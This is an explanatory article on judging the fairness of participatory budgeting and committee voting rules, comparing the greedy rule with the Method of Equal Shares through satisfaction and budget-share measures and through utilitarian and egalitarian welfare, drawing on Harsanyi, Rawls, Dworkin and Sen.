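# Egalitarian welfare, utilitarian welfare and the Gini coefficient as tests of fair voting rules

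## Ballots, budgets and two ways of choosing the winners

Researchers use utilitarian welfare, egalitarian welfare and the Gini coefficient to judge the result of a vote in which several options win at once. Utilitarian welfare is the sum or average of how well all the voters fare. Egalitarian welfare is how well the worst-off voter fares, and the Gini coefficient measures how unequally the voters fare. These measures are useful because two counting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, and someone then has to decide which result is fairer.

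Much of the research concerns participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which projects a public budget pays for. Rey and Maly (2023) trace the practice to Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989 in their survey of the field, *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*. More than 7,000 cities now use it, according to Frederick (2026) in *Participatory budgeting moves beyond the pilot stage in Albuquerque*. Each member of Chicago's city council has $1.5 million a year for their ward, and in most cases residents have a say in how to spend it, according to CBS News' *Chicago alders get $1.5 million for their wards each year*. Poland is a good source of ballot data because its major cities must by law put 0.5% or more of their yearly budgets to such a vote, as Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Participatory Budgeting*.

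Most cities follow roughly the same procedure. Residents propose projects, the city draws up a shortlist with a cost for each project, and residents vote on the shortlist. In the standard model, a project gets full funding or none, and the winners' total cost must stay within the budget.

Cities most often use approval ballots, on which voters list the projects they support without ranking them. They often cap the number of approvals. Warsaw, for example, lets each voter approve up to 15 local projects and 10 citywide ones. An approval ballot is easy to fill in, but it doesn't show how much a voter wants each project, or whether the voter opposes the unlisted projects or doesn't care about them. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) gives an example from the 16th arrondissement of Paris. In 2019, a €560,000 refurbishment of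 a sports facility received 775 votes there, and a €3,000 school project to build a board game received 670. The totals are close, even though it seems unlikely that residents valued the two projects almost equally.

If every option costs the same, the budget fixes how many can win, and the vote becomes a committee election, such as the choice of a faculty council or a list of finalists. In *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, Lackner and Skowron (2022) give an example in which they consider three different committees sensible for the same ballots. A hundred voters have three seats to fill. Sixty-six of them approve candidates a, b and c, thirty-three approve only d, and one approves only e. The committee of a, b and c contains the candidates with the most votes, but 34 voters have nobody they approve of on it. The committee of a, d and e gives every voter one approved member.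 The committee of a, b and d gives the 66 voters who approve a, b and c two of the three seats, roughly in proportion to their share of the electorate.

### The greedy rule

Cities usually use the greedy rule. It goes through the projects from most votes to fewest, funds each one that fits the remaining budget, and skips any that does not. In the three-seat election, it picks a, b and c.

Ignoring cost when ordering projects can be justified by assuming that a voter's satisfaction with an approved project equals the project's cost. A project with six votes then yields six units of satisfaction per unit of money, whether it is a playground or a bridge, so the projects with the most votes yield the most satisfaction per unit of money. Funding projects in order of votes may still fall short of the highest possible total satisfaction, because a large project may not fit in the remaining budget.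 Baychkov, Brill and Utke (2026) note in *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting* that one more project would be enough to bring the total up to the maximum.

However, no step considers which voters already have a funded project. Kraiczy, Robinson and Elkind point out in *Streamlining Equal Shares* that 51% of the voters control the whole budget if they support enough projects to exhaust it. Peters and colleagues make the same point with Circleville, an invented city of four districts with $400,000 to spend. Residents vote only for projects in their own district, so the most populous district's projects get the most votes and the 280,000 residents of the other three districts get nothing. Many real cities guard against this by dividing the money between districts in advance and holding separate votes. But then a project on a district border loses its supporters on the other side,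 and cyclists spread across the city cannot combine their votes.

*Comparison with other voting systems for participatory budgeting*, a page on Peters's website about the rival rule, also argues that the greedy rule gives proposers little reason to economise, because a project's chance of winning hardly depends on its cost. Proposers therefore gain by bundling several small projects into a big one. The page acknowledges that the greedy rule is easier to understand and leads to higher average satisfaction.

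### The Method of Equal Shares

The alternative is the Method of Equal Shares (equal shares for short). Peters and Skowron devised it as Rule X for committee elections, and with Pierczyński they extended it to projects with different costs. Kraiczy and colleagues list Świecie and Wieliczka in Poland, Aarau and Winterthur in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands among the places that have used it.

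The rule starts by dividing the budget equally among the voters as virtual money. Each voter's share can pay only for projects that voter approved. A project is affordable if its supporters together have enough left to cover the cost. In each round, the rule funds one affordable project and subtracts what its supporters pay from their shares. It stops when no affordable project remains.

Supporters split a project's cost as equally as they can. A supporter who can't afford an equal share pays all the money they have left, and the others split the rest equally. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, on the same website, gives the example of a €50 project with five supporters. If all five have enough money, each pays €10. If two have only €5 left, they pay €5 each and the other three pay €13.33 each.

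When several projects are affordable, the rule funds the one with the lowest payment per unit of satisfaction. Write c(p) for the cost of project p and bᵢ for the money voter i has left, and again let satisfaction with an approved project equal its cost. For each affordable project, Baychkov and colleagues look for the number ρ that solves

$$\sum_{i \text{ approves } p} \min\bigl(b_i,\ \rho \cdot c(p)\bigr) = c(p)$$

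and the project with the smallest ρ wins the round. The left-hand side is the total that supporters pay if each of them gives ρ for every unit of satisfaction or, failing that, all the money they have left.

When every supporter can pay in full, ρ is 1 divided by the number of votes, so the first winner is the affordable project with the most votes. In later rounds, supporters who have run short of money count for less, and those who have spent everything count for nothing. In the €50 example with two poor supporters, ρ is 13.33 divided by 50, or about 0.267, the same as for a project with 3.75 fully paying supporters. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* calls 3.75 the project's effective vote count.

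Another version counts projects instead of their cost. Each approved project then yields one unit of satisfaction, so ρ is the full payment itself, as defined in *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026). This version favours cheap projects and can pick different winners.

### Money left over

The three-seat election shows the main practical weakness of equal shares, which is that it can leave seats unfilled. If each seat costs 100, the budget is 300 and every voter starts with 3. The 66 supporters of a, b and c have 198 together. After paying for a's seat, they have 98 left, which is 2 short of the cost of a second. The 33 supporters of d have 99, which is 1 short of the cost of their first. The rule therefore stops after filling one of the three seats.

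Few elections are as awkward as that, but the rule normally leaves some money unspent. If a voter approves a single project and it attracts too few votes to win, that voter's share of the budget goes unused. Faliszewski and colleagues ran the rule on ballots from seven Polish cities and found that it spent, on average, 50% of the money when districts voted separately and 32% when all projects competed in one citywide vote. *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* gives 60 to 70% for Warsaw, and over 90% in a simulation that kept only ballots with at least eight approvals. The seven-city data include Wrocław and Zabrze, where a voter can choose just one local and one citywide project, which probably explains part of the gap.

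Governments rarely want to leave money unspent. Kraiczy and colleagues mention "use it or lose it" policies, under which underspending this year means a smaller budget next year. So in practice equal shares nearly always comes with a completion, a further step that spends the leftover money.

One completion method is to spend the remaining money using the greedy rule, which funds the unfunded projects in order of votes. In the three-seat election, this adds b and c to a, producing the same committee that the greedy rule would have chosen on its own.

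The more common completion raises every voter's starting sum. The city repeatedly reruns equal shares, adding one unit of virtual money per voter each time, until no other project fits the real budget or the next increase would push the total cost over it. In the three-seat election, one increase is enough. With 4 units each, the 66 voters hold 264 and can pay for a and b, and the 33 voters hold 132 and can pay for d, so the committee is a, b and d. On these ballots, whether equal shares differs from the greedy rule depends only on which completion is used.

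Raising the starting sum has drawbacks. Some voters still have nothing to spend their virtual money on, so the others direct more than an equal share of the real budget. The search can also stop too early. Kraiczy and colleagues found a real election in which an increase added an asphalt project that put the total over budget, so the procedure stopped with less than 15% of the money spent. A further increase would have replaced the asphalt project with a gravel one and spent 60%. Such cases seem to be unusual. In the Polish data of Faliszewski and colleagues, raising the starting sum brought average spending to 88% of the budget in district votes and 98% in citywide ones. Adding a greedy top-up at the end raised these figures to 95% and 99.9%, and they recommend this combination as the default.

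The strict limit on what supporters can pay can waste money and, worse, shut out a large project that would benefit most voters. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports that in Helenka, a district of Zabrze, equal shares would have left 97% of the voters with no project because of this limit. A claim about "equal shares" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which variant produced the result. For this reason, Pabulib's *Gdynia, Checker 1.0, and a few format updates*, a 2026 notice from the public ballot library that Faliszewski and colleagues set up, introduces separate labels for four variants.

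### Ten voters and four projects

In the next example, ten voters have a budget of 100 and four projects with unequal costs to choose from. The last two columns of the table give the payments in the first round of equal shares, when every voter has 10 and satisfaction with a project equals its cost.

| Project | Cost | Approved by | Payment per supporter | Payment per unit of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
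| A | 60 | voters 1 to 6 | 10 | 1/6 |
| B | 40 | voters 1 to 5 | 8 | 1/5 |
| C | 30 | voters 7 to 9 | 10 | 1/3 |
| D | 10 | voter 10 | 10 | 1 |

The greedy rule funds A, with six votes, and then B, with five. That uses up the budget, and C and D get nothing.

Equal shares also begins with A, which has the lowest payment per unit of satisfaction. Voters 1 to 6 pay 10 each and have nothing left. B has more votes than C or D, but all its supporters have run out of money, so they cannot pay for it. Voters 7 to 9 then pay 10 each for C, and voter 10 pays 10 for D. The winners are A, C and D. They cost exactly 100, so no completion is needed, and unspent money does not explain the difference between the two results.

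The version that counts projects would instead start with B, because 8 is the lowest payment in the table. Voters 1 to 5 would then have 2 each left, which together with voter 6's 10 makes only 20 of the 60 that A costs. The winners would be B, C and D. Voter 6 would have no funded project, and 20 units of the budget would be left, too little for any remaining project.

With cost as the measure of satisfaction, both rules choose A but differ in how they spend the other 40 units of money. The greedy rule funds B, which gives voters 1 to 5 a second project, while the other rule funds C and D, which give voters 7 to 10 their first. Voter 6 fares the same either way. In a direct vote between the two results, the greedy one would presumably win by five to four.

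Anyone who wants to call one of these results fairer has to choose a number to stand for each voter's welfare. Under the greedy result, voter 1's welfare could be 2, the number of funded projects they approved; 100, the total money spent on those projects; or 18, their share of that money if each project's cost is divided equally among its supporters. The ballot doesn't show which measure is right. Rey and Maly stress that, in this literature, satisfaction is something the decision maker assumes about a voter. A separate choice is how to combine the ten voters' numbers into one, by adding them up, taking the lowest or measuring how unequal they are. Any of these methods can be used with any measure of welfare, and changing either can change which result counts as fairer.

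## How one voter's welfare is measured: satisfaction and budget share

Researchers mostly measure a single voter's welfare with one of four numbers. Count, cost and relative satisfaction are estimates of how pleased the voter is with the result. The share is the amount of public money that went to the voter's projects. In the formulas below, W is the set of funded projects, Aᵢ is the set of projects voter i approved, c(p) is the cost of project p, n(p) is the number of voters who approved it, and B is the budget.

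Count satisfaction is the number of funded projects that the voter approved:

$$\text{count}_i = |A_i \cap W|$$

Cost satisfaction is the total cost of those projects:

$$\text{cost}_i = \sum_{p \in A_i \cap W} c(p)$$

Relative satisfaction divides that total by the most the voter could have had within the budget:

$$\text{relative}_i = \frac{\text{cost}_i}{\max\{c(P) : P \subseteq A_i,\ c(P) \le B\}}$$

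The share splits each funded project's cost equally among its supporters and adds up the voter's portions:

$$\text{share}_i = \sum_{p \in A_i \cap W} \frac{c(p)}{n(p)}$$

Rey and Maly attribute count satisfaction and cost satisfaction to a 2019 paper by Nimrod Talmon and Piotr Faliszewski. Lackner, Maly and Rey introduced relative satisfaction and the share in *Fairness in Long-Term Participatory Budgeting* (2021) to compare how groups of residents fare over several years of voting.

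The next table shows all four measures for the ten-voter example, in which the greedy rule funds A and B and equal shares funds A, C and D.

| Measure | Rule | Voters 1 to 5 | Voter 6 | Voters 7 to 9 | Voter 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count satisfaction | Greedy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Count satisfaction | Equal shares | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost satisfaction | Greedy | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost satisfaction | Equal shares | 60 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
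| Relative satisfaction | Greedy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative satisfaction | Equal shares | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share | Greedy | 18 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Share | Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under every measure, a voter scores 0 exactly when the city funds none of the projects on that voter's ballot, so voters 7 to 10 score 0 under the greedy rule. The measures can differ for voters who have at least one funded project. In the equal-shares result, all voters score the same by count satisfaction or share. By cost satisfaction, voter 10 scores a sixth of what voter 1 does, while by relative satisfaction voter 10 scores higher than voter 1.

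Lackner, Maly and Rey proposed relative satisfaction because cost satisfaction depends heavily on how many projects a voter approves. Suppose one voter approves two projects, a neighbour approves the same two and three more, and the city funds all five. The neighbour has higher cost satisfaction, but both have a relative satisfaction of 1 because the city funded every project they approved.

This correction introduces its own distortion. Under equal shares, voters 1 to 6 all get project A and nothing else, but voter 6, who approved only A, scores 1, while the others score 0.6 because they also approved B. If voter 1 had left B off the ballot, equal shares would have funded the same projects and voter 1 would have scored 1. A voter who approves only one cheap project also scores 1 if it is funded, as voter 10 does with a project that costs 10.

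### What an approval is worth to a voter

Cost satisfaction is the usual measure. Maly (2023), in *The core of an approval-based PB instance can be empty*, calls it the de facto standard in real-world applications, and according to *Project Submission Games in Participatory Budgeting* (2025), count satisfaction comes second to it in the research literature. But the popularity of cost satisfaction does little to justify it, and Baychkov, Brill and Peters (2025), in *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares*, acknowledge that it is unclear how to define a voter's satisfaction.

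Maly, Rey and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Participatory Budgeting via Equality of Resources*, illustrate a problem with count satisfaction using Toulouse's 2019 vote, which included a cycling project for €390,000 and a birdhouse project for €2,000. Under count satisfaction, a supporter of both gains as much from the birdhouses as from the cycling project, which seems unlikely.

Under cost satisfaction, the cycling project is worth 195 times as much as the birdhouses. Maly and colleagues argue against letting value follow cost with an example of two parks of equal size in different neighbourhoods, one of which costs more only because land there is more expensive. There is no reason to think that its supporters get more out of it. In *Proportionality in Approval-Based Participatory Budgeting*, Brill, Forster and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in general terms, that cost satisfaction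 makes an inefficient project look better than an equivalent cheaper one. For example, if a contractor doubled the price of a playground, the satisfaction each supporter is counted as getting from it would also double.

The choice between count and cost can matter even with a single voter. In an example from Brill and colleagues, the budget is 5, and the voter approves one project that costs 5 and four that cost 1 each. Under cost satisfaction, the big project is best because it scores 5 and the four small ones score 4 together. Under count satisfaction, the small projects are best because they score 4 and the big one scores 1. With only one voter, the disagreement comes from uncertainty about what that voter wants.

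One compromise is to let satisfaction grow with cost, but more slowly. Brill and colleagues study a family of measures under which a more expensive project gives its supporters at least as much satisfaction as a cheaper one, but no more per unit of money. Count satisfaction and cost satisfaction are the two extremes of this family. Between them are measures that add up the square roots of the costs, or the logarithms of 1 plus each cost. With square roots, the Toulouse cycling project gives about 14 times as much satisfaction as the birdhouses. With logarithms, the ratio depends awkwardly on the unit of money. It is 1.7 if the costs are in euros and 5.4 if they are in thousands of euros.

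None of these formulas helps with the parks, because a project's price is their only input. A large park on cheap land and a small one on expensive land can cost the same, in which case every measure in the family gives them the same value. Brill and colleagues mention that experts could estimate each project's value. A city could also ask voters to score each project, but Maly and colleagues object that this is hard work for voters and that different voters' scores may be impossible to compare.

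Count and cost satisfaction also have weaknesses unrelated to price. Both assign every supporter of a project the same satisfaction from it, whether they live next door or across town. Both also assign voters no satisfaction from funded projects they didn't approve, even if they liked them but had reached the limit on approvals. Rey and Maly add that ballots may not be sincere, since almost none of the rules in the literature prevent voters from gaining by misreporting what they want. A voter who leaves out a popular project because it looks certain to win will seem less satisfied than they are.

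Experiments could in principle settle which measure fits people best, but Amster, Akirav and colleagues, in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), know of none that tests this directly for votes on projects. The closest they found is in Rosenfeld and Talmon's *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (2021). Students at an Israeli university had to spend 50,000 shekels on behalf of the residents of a small apartment building, given only the residents' approval ballots and the projects' costs. Each question offered five sets of projects, each of which maximized the residents' total satisfaction under a different measure.

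The students chose the set based on count satisfaction 49% of the time and the set that gave as many residents as possible at least one approved project 40.5% of the time. In the remaining tenth of cases, they chose sets based on cost satisfaction or two other cost-based measures. A separate group of students saw sets that maximised the product of the residents' satisfactions instead of their sum, and count satisfaction was again the most common choice, at 38.3%.

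This is only indirect evidence against cost satisfaction. The students were choosing for other people and didn't know what the projects were, so they could tell projects apart only by price. The popularity of giving everyone at least one project also suggests that many of them were thinking about how to treat the residents fairly, which is a different question from how much a resident gains from a project.

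Amster and colleagues' own polls give more reason for caution. The researchers asked Israelis to divide a budget between several areas, such as government ministries, and then to choose between pairs of divisions that differed from their ideal. After attention checks, 1,778 responses remained. None of the five standard formulas the researchers compared consistently predicted most people's choices. The formula most like count satisfaction counts the areas that receive at least the person's ideal amount, and about half the responses contradicted it. Dividing money between ministries is not the same as approving projects, but it would still be surprising if one simple formula worked for every voter in a city.

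### Measuring money instead of satisfaction

Maly and colleagues respond to the problem by abandoning estimates of satisfaction. They draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked in a two-part article in 1981 what egalitarians should try to equalise. Equality of welfare would mean that everyone ends up equally satisfied with their life. Dworkin preferred equality of resources, under which society devotes an equal part of its resources to each person's life. One of the main reasons, according to Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin's Auction* (2023), is that equalising satisfaction would give people with expensive tastes much more than people with modest ones, without anyone considering how much less this would leave for everyone else.

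Applied to a public budget, the idea is that the city should put the same effort into satisfying each voter, whatever satisfaction results. The share expresses that effort in money. If the €2,000 birdhouse project has 100 supporters, the city has spent €20 on each of them, and calculating this doesn't require guessing how much they enjoy the project. Maly and colleagues stress that the share isn't meant to measure satisfaction. Its advantage, they argue, is that anyone can check how much the city spent.

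The three-seat election with a hundred voters shows how different budget share is from a count of approved winners. Each seat costs 100. If the committee is a, d and e, every voter has one approved member, so count satisfaction is equal. But the budget share is about 1.5 for each of the 66 supporters of a, about 3 for each of the 33 supporters of d, and 100 for the single supporter of e.

With the committee of a, b and d, the 66 voters have two approved members each and the 33 voters have one. All 99 still have the same share, about 3, because two seats divided among 66 people come to the same amount per person as one seat divided among 33. The last voter has no approved member and a share of zero. Equalising the share thus tends to give each group a part of the budget that matches its size, which is why Lackner, Maly and Rey regard it as a form of proportionality.

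A voter's share can differ from what the voter pays under the Method of Equal Shares, despite the similar names. In the €50 example with two poor supporters, the supporters paid different amounts, but each supporter's share is €10. Payments and shares match in the ten-voter example because the supporters of each funded project could afford to split its cost equally.

### How well the share fits Dworkin's idea

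Dworkin imagined an auction rather than a division of costs among supporters. People on a desert island start with equal means and bid for everything on it. The outcome passes what he called the envy test if nobody would swap their bundle of goods for anyone else's. The price of each item depends on how much other people want it, so a tiny apartment in Manhattan can be worth as much as a large ranch in Wyoming (an example from Pomona College's notes).

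When more people want an apartment, its price rises, but when more people support a park, each supporter's share of its cost falls. This makes sense because only one household can live in the apartment, while another supporter needn't take anything away from the park's other users. Splitting the cost may well be a reasonable way to charge supporters for what the rest of the city goes without. But it adapts Dworkin's auction, and his argument for market prices doesn't automatically support it.

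The envy test isn't much help in a vote on public projects either. Under the greedy rule, voters 7 to 10 get nothing, but they approved neither A nor B, so their ballots give no reason to think they would swap their empty bundle for voter 1's. The greedy result therefore passes the test, even though it spends 18 on voter 1 and nothing on voter 7.

The share depends on other people's ballots, so it can't be written as a personal utility, meaning a number that depends only on the voter's own wishes and the result. Suppose voter 6 also approves B, and the other ballots stay the same. The greedy rule still funds A and B, but B's cost is now divided among six supporters instead of five. Each gets 6.67 from B instead of 8, and voter 1's share drops from 18 to 16.67. If the share measured satisfaction, voter 1 would be worse off because voter 6 also approved B. Maly warns that reading the share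 as satisfaction requires caution, and notes that a more expensive project need not give its supporters a larger share. In the ten-voter example, B costs 40 and gives each supporter 8, while D costs 10 and gives its only supporter 10.

A harder problem is that equal spending may benefit voters unequally. Under equal shares, the city spends 10 on every voter, but voters 1 to 6 can use a project worth 60, while voter 10 gets one worth 10. People who want what many others want get more for the same money. In the example of the two parks, if both neighbourhoods have the same number of supporters, equal spending on each supporter also buys a smaller park where land is more expensive.

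Dworkin would accept some of these inequalities and not others. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (*Philosophical Review*, 2000) summarises his position as the view that a distribution should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". It may reflect people's choices, but not their natural advantages or disadvantages. For people born with disabilities, he proposed compensation equal to the insurance people would have bought if they hadn't known whether they would need it. The share includes no such correction. If a city spends a large sum on step-free access and only a few wheelchair users approve it, each of them has a large share. Someone trying to equalise shares would conclude that the city had been too generous to them.

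### Why the average share cannot separate two rules

However the votes fall, the shares add up to the total cost of the funded projects that have at least one supporter. To see this, add up the shares of all the voters and group the terms by project. Each funded project p contributes c(p)/n(p) once for each of its n(p) supporters, so

$$\sum_i \text{share}_i = \sum_{p \in W} n(p) \cdot \frac{c(p)}{n(p)} = \sum_{p \in W} c(p)$$

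where the sums over W leave out any project that nobody approved. Maly and colleagues use this identity in one of their proofs. Cost satisfaction works differently, because it counts the full cost of a project once for every supporter. Project A adds 360 to the ten voters' total cost satisfaction but only 60 to their total share.

If every funded project has a supporter, the average share is therefore the money spent divided by the number of voters. In the ten-voter example it is 10 under both rules, although four voters get nothing under the greedy rule and every voter gets something under equal shares. The version of equal shares that counts projects funds B, C and D for a total of 80, so its average is 8. A lower average share only shows that a rule left money unspent. Comparing rules by share requires looking at how the shares are spread across voters.

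### Fair share

If the average can't say whether a voter got enough, a target for each voter might. Maly and colleagues start from the principle that each of the n voters deserves an equal part of the budget, B/n. Some voters approve so little that they couldn't reach this amount even if the city funded everything on their ballot, so the definition includes a limit:

$$\text{fair share}_i = \min\left\{\frac{B}{n},\ \sum_{p \in A_i} \frac{c(p)}{n(p)}\right\}$$

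An outcome satisfies fair share if every voter's share is at least this large. In the ten-voter example, the fair share is 10 for everyone. Equal shares gives each voter exactly this amount, but the greedy rule gives less to voters 7 to 10.

When every voter's fair share is B/n, the city can meet the target only by spending its entire budget and giving every voter exactly the same share. The shares can't add up to more than B, so if nobody has less than B/n, nobody can have more.

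Giving every voter a fair share is often impossible. Suppose two voters each approve a different project, each project costs 1, and the budget is 1. Each voter's fair share is 1/2, but the city can afford only one project, so one voter gets a share of 1 and the other gets 0, whatever the counting rule. In real elections, too, even the best possible outcomes usually fall well short of fair share. Maly and colleagues also prove that deciding whether an election has a fair-share outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

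They therefore consider weaker requirements. One is that each voter should be at most one extra project away from their fair share, even if that project would exceed the budget. The two-voter example meets this requirement, because adding the losing voter's project would give them their fair share. But some elections can't meet it, such as one with three projects that cost 3 each, a budget of 5, and three voters who each approve a different pair of projects. Every voter's fair share is 5/3, or about 1.67, and each project gives each of its two supporters 1.5. Only one project fits the budget, so one voter gets nothing, and one more project would bring them only to 1.5.

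Another requirement, local fair share, rules out an outcome if one could add a project and still leave all of that project's supporters below their fair share. Maly and colleagues prove that this requirement can always be met, using a version of equal shares in which voters pay for a project in proportion to the share they get from it rather than their satisfaction.

Both weaker requirements are easy to meet. In the ten-voter example, the greedy result passes both, because adding C would bring voters 7 to 9 exactly to their fair share of 10, and adding D would do the same for voter 10. An outcome can therefore count as locally fair while 40% of the voters have nothing. The proof by Maly and colleagues shows that their version of equal shares meets a slightly stronger requirement, which the greedy result fails: any added project would take at least one supporter above B/n.

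Even this stronger guarantee doesn't protect every voter. In the first round of the share-based version, supporters of each of the four projects would pay one unit of money per unit of share, so all four tie. If the tie-break favours A, the winners are A, C and D, and everyone has a share of 10. If it favours B, the winners are B, C and D, as in the version that counts projects, and voter 6 gets nothing.

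## Total welfare and the worst-off voter

Fair share compares each voter's result with a target. Utilitarian and egalitarian welfare need no target. They reduce all the voters' numbers to one, by adding them up or by taking the lowest. Write uᵢ(W) for voter i's welfare, by any of the four measures, when the city funds the set of projects W. With n voters,

$$\text{utilitarian}(W) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(W) \qquad\qquad \text{egalitarian}(W) = \min_{1 \le i \le n} u_i(W)$$

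Some papers report the average instead of the total, but the two always rank results the same way on the same ballots. Researchers also call egalitarian welfare maximin or maxmin welfare, because the aim is to maximise the minimum.

The next table gives both figures for the ten-voter example, in which the greedy rule funds A and B and equal shares funds A, C and D.

| Measure of welfare | Total, greedy | Total, equal shares | Lowest, greedy | Lowest, equal shares |
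|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost satisfaction | 560 | 460 | 0 | 10 |
| Count satisfaction | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Relative satisfaction | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Share | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

Equal shares has the higher minimum in every row because it funds A, C and D, the only affordable set that gives every voter something. Voter 6 approved only A, voters 7 to 9 only C and voter 10 only D, and those three projects use up the budget.

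The totals are less consistent. Both results include A, so any difference comes from the other 40 units of money. By cost satisfaction, B adds 40 for each of its five supporters, or 200, while C and D together add 100. By count satisfaction, B adds 5, and C and D add 4. But by relative satisfaction, B raises five voters from 0.6 to 1, which adds 2, while C and D raise four voters from 0 to 1, which adds 4. The greedy rule has the higher total on two measures and the lower total on the third, so a claim that one rule has "higher utilitarian welfare" needs to state which measure it uses.

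### Harsanyi's argument for the total

The best-known argument for adding up people's utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that each person, and whoever judges on behalf of society, ranks gambles by expected utility, meaning the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that if every person is indifferent between two gambles, society is too. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

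The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining someone who must choose between two societies and would have an equal chance of being any member of the one they chose. That person's expected utility in each society is the average utility of its members, so they should choose the society with the higher average.

In the ten-voter example, the greedy result would give this person a 50% chance of a cost satisfaction of 100, a 10% chance of 60 and a 40% chance of nothing, for an average of 56. Equal shares would give a 60% chance of 60, a 30% chance of 30 and a 10% chance of 10, for an average of 46. Many people would still choose equal shares, because it guarantees them some satisfaction.

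Harsanyi would answer that a proper utility already includes a person's attitude to risk. Cost satisfaction doesn't, since it is just a sum of money. Suppose a voter's utility is the square root of their cost satisfaction, so that extra money matters less to those who already have a lot. The totals are then about 58 for the greedy rule and 66 for equal shares, which reverses the result. If utility is instead the sum of the square roots of each project's cost, the greedy rule wins again, by 78 to 66. Harsanyi's theorem is a good reason to add up utilities, but an approval ballot doesn't reveal utilities of that kind.

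### Rawls and the worst-off

Defenders of the minimum usually cite the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asked what principles free and rational people would agree on if they started as equals and nobody knew their own talents or place in society. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and would then accept social and economic inequalities only if these most benefited the least advantaged.

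Rawls meant his principles for the "basic structure of society", not for a vote on playgrounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes his thought experiment as a way to reason about the most basic principles of social and political justice. His least advantaged are a social group rather than the one voter who fares worst in an election. He measured their position by primary goods rather than satisfaction. These are things people need whatever their plans in life, such as rights, income and wealth. A society could follow Rawls in its constitution and its taxes and still let a district choose its projects by majority. The minimum therefore needs its own defence as a test of voting rules. The obvious one is that everyone pays for the budget, so nobody should get nothing from it.

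Harsanyi thought the maximin principle was wrong even as a rule for one person's choices under uncertainty. His 1975 essay *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, one tedious and badly paid in New York, the other interesting and well paid in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight on a plane that has a tiny chance of crashing. Anyone who judges each option by its worst outcome must take the New York job, which is absurd.

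But Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already separated maximin as a standard of distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and said that his reasons for the first didn't depend on the second. The Chicago example is an objection only to the second. A similar worry applies to distribution, though, because maximin lets a small gain for the worst-off person outweigh any loss to any number of people who remain better off than that person.

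### Comparing one voter with another

Both calculations compare people, but they compare different things. Amartya Sen set out the distinction in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970).

Judging results by total welfare requires comparing different voters' gains. Someone who prefers the greedy result on this ground has to believe that voters 1 to 5 gain more from B than voters 7 to 10 gain from C and D, but doesn't have to know who was better off to begin with. If voter 7's welfare were 1,000 higher under every possible result, both totals would rise by 1,000 and the gap between them would stay the same.

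Comparing results by their minimum requires comparing voters' levels of welfare. One has to know whether voter 10 with project D is worse off than voter 1 with project A, but not by how much. Applying the same increasing function, such as the square root, to every voter's number does not change which voter is worst off or which result has the higher minimum. As the earlier square root example showed, it can reverse which result has the higher total.

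In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers started from a few standard conditions, such as treating all people alike and preferring a result that is better for someone and worse for nobody. They proved that if gains in welfare can be compared between people but levels cannot, adding up welfare is the only method that meets these conditions. If levels can be compared but gains cannot, two further conditions, one of them a mild preference for equality, lead to leximin, a refined version of the minimum.

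Approval ballots don't show how much each voter gains or how well off each voter is, so every measure of satisfaction has to assume how voters compare. Count satisfaction assumes that an approved project is worth the same to everyone. Relative satisfaction assumes that getting the best affordable part of one's ballot is worth the same to everyone, which amounts to measuring each voter's satisfaction in a different unit. Such a change of units can affect both the total and the minimum. In the example, it reverses the comparison of totals and changes who is worst off under equal shares, from voter 10 by cost satisfaction to voters 1 to 5 by relative satisfaction.

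All four measures always agree on whether the minimum is 0, because a comparison with zero is the only one that doesn't depend on the measure.

### Who gains from a high total

*Maxmin Participatory Budgeting* (Sreedurga, Bhardwaj and Narahari, 2022) illustrates the main objection to total welfare with three villages that share a school-building budget of $50 million. Village X has 10,000 residents, Y has 6,000 and Z has 2,000, and everyone approves exactly the schools proposed in their own village. Three schools in X, costing $10 million, $20 million and $20 million, would use the whole budget. Funding them gives the highest possible total cost satisfaction, $50 million for each of 10,000 people, or $500 billion. This total does not show that the other 8,000 residents get no school.

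Cost satisfaction also skews the total toward expensive projects. It counts a project's full cost once for every supporter, so the total mostly reflects how the supporters of a few big projects fared. In the ten-voter example, project A accounts for 360 of the 460 even under equal shares. Count satisfaction instead favors small projects, since a city can raise the total by funding many of them.

### When the minimum stops distinguishing

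The election from Lackner and Skowron shows a limitation of measuring welfare by the worst-off voter. A hundred voters fill three seats. Sixty-six of them approve candidates a, b and c, thirty-three approve d, and one approves e.

| Committee | Total count satisfaction | Lowest count satisfaction | Voters with no approved member |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 198 | 0 | 34 |
| a, b, d | 165 | 0 | 1 |
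| a, d, e | 100 | 1 | 0 |

Replacing c with d gives 33 people their first representative but leaves the minimum unchanged. Then replacing b with e raises the minimum by giving one person their first representative, but takes a representative away from 66 people. Someone who cares about the worst-off might still consider the first change much more important than the second.

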